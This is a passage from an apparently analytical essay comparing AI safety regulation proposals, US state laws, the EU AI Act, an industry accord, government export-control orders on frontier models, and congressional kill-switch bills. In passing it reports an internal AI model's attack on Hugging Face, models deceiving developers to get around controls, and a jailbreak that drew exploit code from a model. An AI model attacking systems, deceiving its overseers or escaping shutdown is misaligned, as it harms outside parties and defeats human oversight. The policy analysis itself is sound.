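Suppose the tests showed that a new model gave real help to someone trying to make a dangerous virus. During the voluntary period, the developer could delay the launch and add safeguards, or launch anyway and argue that the tests were wrong. Once the tests were compulsory, the developer couldn't launch the model in the United States until it passed. But the developer could still use the model inside the company, and the plan doesn't forbid a launch abroad.

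Hassabis had discussed the proposal with the White House, European officials and competing developers, and hoped to start the body by the end of the year, according to Deutscher's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). Within three days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

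### Amodei's agency and Altman's forum

Dario Amodei had asked for something stronger a month earlier in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block or reverse a release. He compared AI models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. He had previously supported only transparency laws, because he thought the risks were too vague for lawmakers to target. He now thought they were clear enough in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research done by AI, which could speed up the other three.

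Anthropic (2026) published a detailed version of this proposal. It would cover companies that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Outside evaluators with no financial interest in the developer would review its risk assessments. Officials could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random, so that a company couldn't pick the most lenient. The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

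Anthropic also suggested restraining the agency by requiring it to go to court for each penalty, or by letting it act only on listed violations, not on its own opinion of a model's risk. Anthropic had good reason to worry about officials, since the Pentagon had blacklisted it and a Commerce Department order briefly forced it to withdraw two models that June.

Sam Altman put more weight on agreement between countries. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told G7 leaders in June, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). Two weeks later he proposed a US-led international forum of government representatives and independent experts. It would set standards, analyse risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a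 precedent. But AI development is harder to inspect than a nuclear plant because developers train models in data centres that outsiders can hardly see into, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

| Proposal | Who pays | Who decides | Can it stop a release? | Does it cover models used only inside the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
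| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly the AI industry | A board with independent experts, under federal oversight | Not at first; later, in the United States | No provision |
| Amodei's aviation-style agency | Government or a common industry fund, among other options | A government agency, drawing on outside evaluators | Yes, for four kinds of risk | Yes, in risk reports, if they are much riskier than public models |
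| Altman's international forum | Not specified | Governments and independent experts | No stated power, but it could deny access to rule-breakers | Not specified |

An international body like Altman's forum, which looks weakest in the table, doesn't need its own enforcement powers. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* gives two precedents from finance. National regulators enforce the Basel Committee's rules on how much capital banks must hold, and countries that ignore the Financial Action Task Force's standards on money laundering risk being blacklisted, which deters lenders. AI has no comparable enforcement yet. In November, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and three other companies signed a text in Paris supporting independent assessments, but the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security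 of the AI* (2026).

The three plans could also coexist. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) set out OpenAI's support for compulsory national rules, industry standards and international standards together.

### Capture and open models

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules, but CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes him as saying that "the dispute is over who writes them". Regulatory capture is unusually easy when an industry pays for its regulator, supplies most of the regulator's experts and helps write its tests.

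The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends letting AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for the people who define "safe". That seems right, because outsiders can more easily notice a rigged test than a threshold quietly set too high. The people defining "safe" would need neutral funding from elsewhere, though, and the government's own testing office has struggled to keep a director. Even at FINRA, where public members hold a majority on the board, critics worry that those members drift towards the industry's view.

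Capture could also narrow what a standards body measures. According to the article, a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear would leave out jobs, privacy and inequality, and the public might not trust it. Hassabis's plan is open to this criticism, since almost all its tests concern catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

Open-source developers fear the cost and delay of testing. The exemption for weaker models protects most of them, and Lehane says that most open models compete more on cost and control than on ability. But the strongest open models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, might well count as frontier-class, and testing them before release is especially valuable because nobody can recall them afterward.

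The rule would be hard to enforce. A Chinese company could skip the test and post its model on a Chinese website, where Americans could download it. The US government could stop American firms from hosting or selling the model, which would deter businesses but not criminals. American open-source developers therefore have a fair complaint that they would carry most of the burden.

The benchmarks could also leave some dangerous models untested. If the body keeps raising the score that makes a model frontier-class, a model slightly behind the best might never qualify, even if it were more dangerous than anything the body had tested a year earlier. A fixed level of danger would be a better trigger for testing than performance close to that of the best models.

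### Internal models, pauses and prohibition

Hassabis's tests begin when a developer plans a release, so the standards body might never have seen the unreleased model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hassabis left room to tighten the scheme if necessary, but the body would need a legal right to inspect companies, as FINRA's examiners have. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developers currently decide whether to let outsiders test their models, and the testing is done one release at a time under secrecy agreements.

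Anthropic's proposal would partly close this gap by requiring a report every six months covering any internal model much riskier than the public ones. Lehane wrote that OpenAI was developing its own system for monitoring internal use and reporting serious incidents. Both would give officials more information, but neither clearly lets them stop a company from using a model in its own research.

A slowdown is even harder to enforce. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wanted an international organisation that could help slow frontier development when needed. Hassabis wanted his proposed standards body to have a similar power, but his plan doesn't explain how it would check that a developer had slowed down or what would happen to one that refused.

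Government supervision would help with one obstacle, antitrust law. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that an investor couldn't use antitrust law to stop the New York Stock Exchange from fixing brokers' commissions, because Congress had given the SEC power over those rates. If Congress gave an agency similar power over the pace of AI development, competitors could probably agree under its supervision to limits that would be illegal in a private agreement. This may be the best reason to prefer a supervised body to a private one.

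Some critics think this approach is too mild. They argue that if AI developers believe their work might kill everyone, governments should prohibit superintelligence rather than just test for it. At an AI safety event in Washington in September, Senator Bernie Sanders called for "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry", CNA reported.

However, a ban would need much of the same machinery. Officials would have to define superintelligence, measure how close a model was to it, inspect data centres and persuade China to do the same. A standards body could start work on the measurements. But it could also do harm by officially certifying models that nobody knows how to control, making continued development look safer than it was.

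Amodei thinks stricter rules may become necessary if AI systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes, but he doesn't want lawmakers to impose them before the evidence supports them. In his essay, he also complains that Congress can take years to act while AI changes in months, and that current policy is already at least a year behind. If so, lawmakers who wait for clear evidence of the next danger could again act too late.

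### What the companies signed

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX (through its AI business, xAI). "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general. The accord fits on one page, and Trump described its approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

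The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the accord. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities, and to keep them from hacking other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor will each check that those controls work. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies will also meet to agree on best practices. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

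The accord is much weaker than FINRA. No law requires a company to sign or stay, no agency can fine one that breaks its commitments, and nobody outside a company can stop a release. The government has not appointed a common auditor, and there is no single method of testing, as Kumari explains in *US AI accord*. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, as banks did with the rating agencies.

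The accord goes further than Hassabis's plan by covering models during training. A company that kept its promise would have to watch for the kind of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack, even in a model it never meant to release.

On 3 December the government's AI task force met the six companies to set dates, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to CNA, the companies will only "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

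Oddly, the AI auditors may start work a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against, and those standards will be the companies' own. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against rules that somebody else wrote. The accord's requirement that the auditor be independent also leaves a lot open. By the standard in Anthropic's own June framework, for example, Accenture would be a doubtful auditor for Anthropic because it has a large contract with the company.

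The auditors could still be useful. Meta and xAI, which got some of the lowest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, have now promised to let an outsider check their controls. The accord doesn't require them to publish what the auditors find, so the benefit to the public will depend on whether the companies choose to.

### Industry bodies without a supervisor

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, days after the first White House commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum has helped create a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research and has published guidance on safety frameworks and on testing for dangerous abilities. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

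This work is worthwhile, particularly the sharing, since competitors have little reason to warn one another. But the forum doesn't license or fine its members, and the pauses of 2026 were decisions by individual companies.

By September 2026 three of the founders, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were working on a new body based on Hassabis's idea, as OpenAI confirmed. They planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, and had originally wanted federal oversight. They then went ahead without it, hoping to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

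Without federal oversight, the new body would be funded by industry, as FINRA is, but would have no SEC to approve its rules or hear appeals. It could write good tests, and the government could adopt them later. However, an agreement among its members on the pace of AI development would have no special protection from antitrust law, and a developer that disliked the tests could refuse to join.

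## Laws and government orders, and what companies did about them

Unlike membership in an industry body, obeying a law is mandatory, so a developer that dislikes a bill has to stop it, change it or comply with it. Most leading developers say they want regulation, and in 2024 California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) gave them a serious chance to support it.

### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's bill was meant to keep models that cost more than $100 million to train from causing "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024). Each developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, similar to the safety frameworks that several companies had already published. The developer could have chosen what went into the protocol, but it would have had to be honest about whether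 it followed the protocol, and outside auditors would have checked.

Developers would also have had to submit their plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation.

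OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August to oppose the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that biological and nuclear dangers were matters of national security, which federal agencies had the expertise to handle. He said everyone would be less prepared if states competed for the same scarce experts. He also warned of a "patchwork of state laws" and said that engineers might leave California. Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was slightly unfair, since Kwon objected to giving state officials responsibility for weapons risks. But he didn't identify any duty that OpenAI would be unable to meet.

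Kwon's best point was about expertise. When the US government wanted one of OpenAI's models tested in 2026, a federal office tested it, and no state had anything comparable. His warning about engineers leaving was much weaker, because the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based.

He also relied on federal action, and the main example in his letter was President Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked five months later. Kwon listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. They dealt with a federal safety institute, access to research computing, and education, and none would have let an official stop a dangerous release.

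### Anthropic's amendments

In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It mainly objected to creating a state agency to write detailed safety guidance, and to enforcement before a model had done any harm. Legislators dropped the agency and narrowed enforcement before harm. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom that August, Anthropic (2024) called the new version about halfway between the original and its own proposal. Dario Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that he wasn't certain.

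He still objected that the attorney general could ask a court to act before any harm occurred, that the deadlines for reporting incidents were too short, and that the whistleblower protections were "overly expansive".

A researcher at a leading company told The Nation (2024) that colleagues in safety seemed broadly to support the bill and were "annoyed" by Anthropic's requests. Wiener welcomed most of the requests but was reasonably reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurs, since a court can't undo an epidemic.

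Anthropic preferred lawsuits because it thought safety testing was still closer to research than to engineering, so officials who wrote detailed rules in 2024 would probably get them wrong. Amodei wrote that such rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. In June 2026, slightly ahead of that schedule, he asked for an agency that could block releases, so his 2024 position doesn't look like an attempt to put off regulation forever.

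Google and Meta both wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Meta said the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, according to ThePrint. Elon Musk supported the bill on X, although it would probably have covered his company, xAI. The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, but Nancy Pelosi, a prominent California member of Congress, criticised it as bad for innovation (JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024)).

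### The employees and the veto

About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly backed the bill on 9 September, Axios reported in *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Those who still worked at OpenAI, Google or Meta were contradicting their employers. The 2026 statement signed by more than 1,100 AI staff had support from management, but it asked only for tools that might be useful later and did not back a particular bill.

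William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, answered Kwon's letter the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024). They pointed out that OpenAI had already promised to meet most of the bill's requirements at the White House and in Seoul. They said it had threatened to leave Europe over the AI Act and then stayed. They alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4 early in India in breach of its own safety procedures. They wrote that Sam Altman had often called for regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it".

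They accused OpenAI of bad faith, which is harder to prove because a company can sincerely prefer a federal law to a state one. But supporting a law that doesn't exist yet requires nothing of a company, and following OpenAI's preference would have left developers with no binding safety rules in the meantime.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so, and that the bill could therefore give people a "false sense of security". He also objected that it didn't consider whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting.

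He was right that cost is a crude measure of danger. A cheap model trained on biological data might help somebody make a virus more than an expensive chatbot would. That is a reason to add small models to the bill, although adding them would have made companies oppose it even more. Covering only the largest models would still have been better than covering none. His complaint about where a system is used makes sense for software that screens job applicants, but not for a general model that anybody could use to plan an attack from home.

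### What passed instead

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state on the most capable models. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which his office described as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law, to create a "level playing field" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener). Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they responded to opponents by dropping the independent audits due to start in 2030, raising the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million, and removing a provision letting the attorney general adjust parts of the law by regulation.

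Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto. Anthropic had endorsed the bill. OpenAI had asked him to treat companies as complying if they had signed up to similar federal or European commitments.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to replace much of it with terms close to California's. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

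The European Union's AI Act is older and broader than either state law. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, took effect in August 2025. Developers of all such models must provide documentation, follow a copyright policy and summarise their training data, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" have further duties.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act, strictest tier for general-purpose models |
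|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Threshold | 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million in training | 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Close to SB 53's | 10²⁵ calculations |
| Main duties | Safety plan, outside audits, ability to shut models down | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Close to SB 53's, with incident reports within 72 hours | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect against theft |
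| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can officials stop a model? | Yes, through a court | No | No | Yes, the European Commission can order a recall |

Neither American law lets officials stop a release, a power that Anthropic had worked to narrow in SB 1047. The penalties are also smaller. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on computing power for a model could have faced a $100 million penalty for a first violation. SB 53's maximum is $1 million, which matters to a company with billions in revenue mainly for the publicity.

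SB 53 improves on a voluntary promise by making a company's published framework binding, but its rules on reporting incidents are less satisfactory. A loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only in limited circumstances. It isn't obvious that OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face under these rules.

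The EU's law is the strongest of these on paper. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code on how to comply with it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does.

In May 2026 European negotiators agreed to delay most of the act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. The delay postpones protection against biased hiring software. The duties on developers of general-purpose models, including those on catastrophic risk, kept their original dates.

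### The attempts to override state laws

The "patchwork" of state laws that Kwon complained about in 2024 became a main argument for stopping states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have suspended most state AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the suspension. Supporters of the suspension tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill that autumn but failed.

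Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told agencies to look at withholding some federal grants from states whose laws they found burdensome. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

A single national rule is a reasonable goal, because a developer releases the same model in every state, and fifty definitions of a serious incident would waste effort that could go into safety. But the 2025 attempts to override state rules would not have put a national one in their place. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July that lawmakers had still not agreed on a federal framework. Amodei had written in his 2024 letter that Congress probably wouldn't act in time.

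Anthropic hasn't been entirely consistent about this either. Its draft federal bill of October 2026 would have set national standards for most of what California now requires, but Amodei's principles a few weeks later left states free to go further. The later position is better, because Congress often takes years to update a law and states can fill the gaps in the meantime.

### Campaign money

Companies and investors also spent money to influence who would write the laws. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its biggest backers were Marc Andreessen's investment firm and two private donors, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.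 Meta put about $65 million into its own groups, which focus on state elections.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. The two industry sums total more than nine times that amount, though Public First Action also has other donors.

These donations are better evidence of what the donors want than their general statements about regulation. Altman says a democratic process should decide how fast AI develops, while OpenAI's president, Brockman, was helping to pay for a campaign against a legislator who had used that process to pass a safety law. Brockman gave the money personally, and he may sincerely think a federal law would be better. Anthropic's gift fits its public position more closely, but the company also stands to benefit. It already does much of what the safeguards would require, so they would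 cost its less careful competitors more.

The bigger budgets don't seem to have made much difference. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026), an analysis of the November elections, concluded that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. It also found little sign that AI was a deciding issue for voters outside some local races and ballot measures, so neither side's money may have mattered much.

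### Eighteen days in June

While Congress argued, the executive branch restricted two companies' models within a month.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme that let developers offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

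Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order relied on export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, but it also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

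Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company had learned only by word of mouth that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards.

Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the exercise with weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

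This is Anthropic's account, and the company had an interest in making the flaw look minor. The Amazon researchers did get past a safeguard on a model that Anthropic considered unusually good at hacking. But the comparison with weaker models is a fair test of whether the order made anyone safer, because taking Fable 5 offline achieved very little if an attacker could get the same help from a model still on sale. Specialists at the Commerce Department's testing office had tried the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, thought them extremely strong.

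Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also refused harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Customers got Fable 5 back the next day, after 18 days without it, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

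Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, set conditions for lifting the controls, and Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could bring the controls back if the company failed to do this or circumstances changed, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

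### OpenAI's limited launch

The government treated OpenAI more gently two weeks after the order against Anthropic. OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 before the launch and, at the government's request, began the release on 26 June with a small group of trusted partners. Accounts differ on who chose them. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, while *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had individually approved about 20 names.

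Altman's complaint supports the second version. He wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, the testing office ran more tests, and by 8 July the Commerce Department had cleared the model for general release.

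In these cases, governments acted quickly when one official could sign an order, but much more slowly when legislators had to agree on the rules. Officials acted three days after Anthropic's launch and cleared OpenAI's model in under two weeks. Nearly two years passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 took effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until August 2026.

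The charge that officials acted arbitrarily is also well supported, at least in Anthropic's case. They gave no written reasons, chose a legal tool made for exports, and applied it by nationality when the problem was what the model could do. They also had no published standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before they act. Anthropic argued that no developer can rule out jailbreaks completely, so applying the same test to every developer would halt nearly every launch.

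Officials restricted both Anthropic and OpenAI within two weeks, which counts against reading the order as another punishment of Anthropic. The administration had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" over its military red lines. Officials may have been improvising, and by the time they reached OpenAI they had a better idea of what to ask for.

Regulators can act quickly without acting arbitrarily. Food regulators can order a recall in hours, but companies know beforehand what counts as contamination and can challenge the decision afterwards. Anthropic suggested the beginnings of a standard for jailbreaks. It would score each one on how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first measure, based on Anthropic's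 evidence. The government would need its own specialists to do the scoring, because developers have an incentive to give flaws in their own models low scores.

Like Hassabis's proposed tests, the reviews covered only launches, which left out internal testing. Thirteen days after the government cleared GPT-5.6, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which had come from an internal test.

### Bills in Congress

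Two days after that disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

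Roll Call reported that a company without a working switch would face fines of up to $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. Defying an order for a month could cost about $600 million, a large sum even for OpenAI. The bill lets a federal cybersecurity agency decide which companies, models and emergencies it covers. The agency's rules would determine whether the power is any more predictable than the June order was.

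Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason for *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to use such a power in time, and more likely to misuse it. He also warned of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do only the legal minimum. His point about timing is the better one, because OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face without their developer noticing, and nobody can order the shutdown of something they don't know about. The switch also would not affect open models at all.

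Cost is a weaker objection, because OpenAI has since built a system for halting its own models' work, and the bill would mostly require competitors to do the same. Some companies might do only the legal minimum, but several of them do less than that now.

In the Senate, the Republican John Kennedy wanted a narrower version that would let the company decide whether to use the kill switch. He asked for unanimous consent on 16 September, but Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He proposed a committee to study the risks instead, and Kennedy refused because it would add delay.

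Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules. After that, developers would need approval before deploying an advanced system. Courts could dissolve a company that broke the ban, and individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

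The definition is the bill's biggest problem. According to a summary quoted by MeriTalk, it covers any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Some people think such systems already exist. When OpenAI introduced its Astra model in September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote that "AGI has arrived", meaning AI as capable as people, The National reported. If they are right, the bill would ban products that companies already sell. The bill could avoid this by relying more on the other capabilities it lists, such as overthrowing a government or evading a shutdown command, though those are hard to test safely.

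Some AI staff support the bill anyway. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games", and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks catastrophe is the most likely result of the current path. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Congress of the time and quoted Sanders comparing an agreement with China to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison is fair on the need to negotiate with an adversary, but inspectors can count missiles much more easily than they can tell what a data centre is training.

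### The president and the new Congress

Trump has firmly opposed strict rules for most of this time. In early September his officials persuaded every G20 country to back guidelines that favour light regulation, according to The National. He softened a little in early November, when he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Voluntary arrangements like the White House Accord fit that position. The June order doesn't fit it easily, because taking a model away from all its users is a very strong form of regulation.

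California has moved the other way. In September 2026, Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed an executive order to speed up a new state law on independent oversight of AI companies. The law brings back outside checks on developers, which legislators had cut from SB 53 the year before. The Los Angeles Times noted that potential 2028 presidential candidates were rushing to show that they took AI seriously.

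Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and take control in January 2027. Grassley's whistleblower bill, the Kill Switch Act and the Sanders bill will lapse then unless they pass first. According to Transformer's analysis, strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but Trump can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Lieu's bill, which already has a Republican co-sponsor, has a better chance of reaching two-thirds than a ban does.

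Congressional committees can investigate companies without the president's approval. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale says it expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI employees expressed doubts about releasing their companies' strongest models, and a committee could demand the internal test results behind those doubts.
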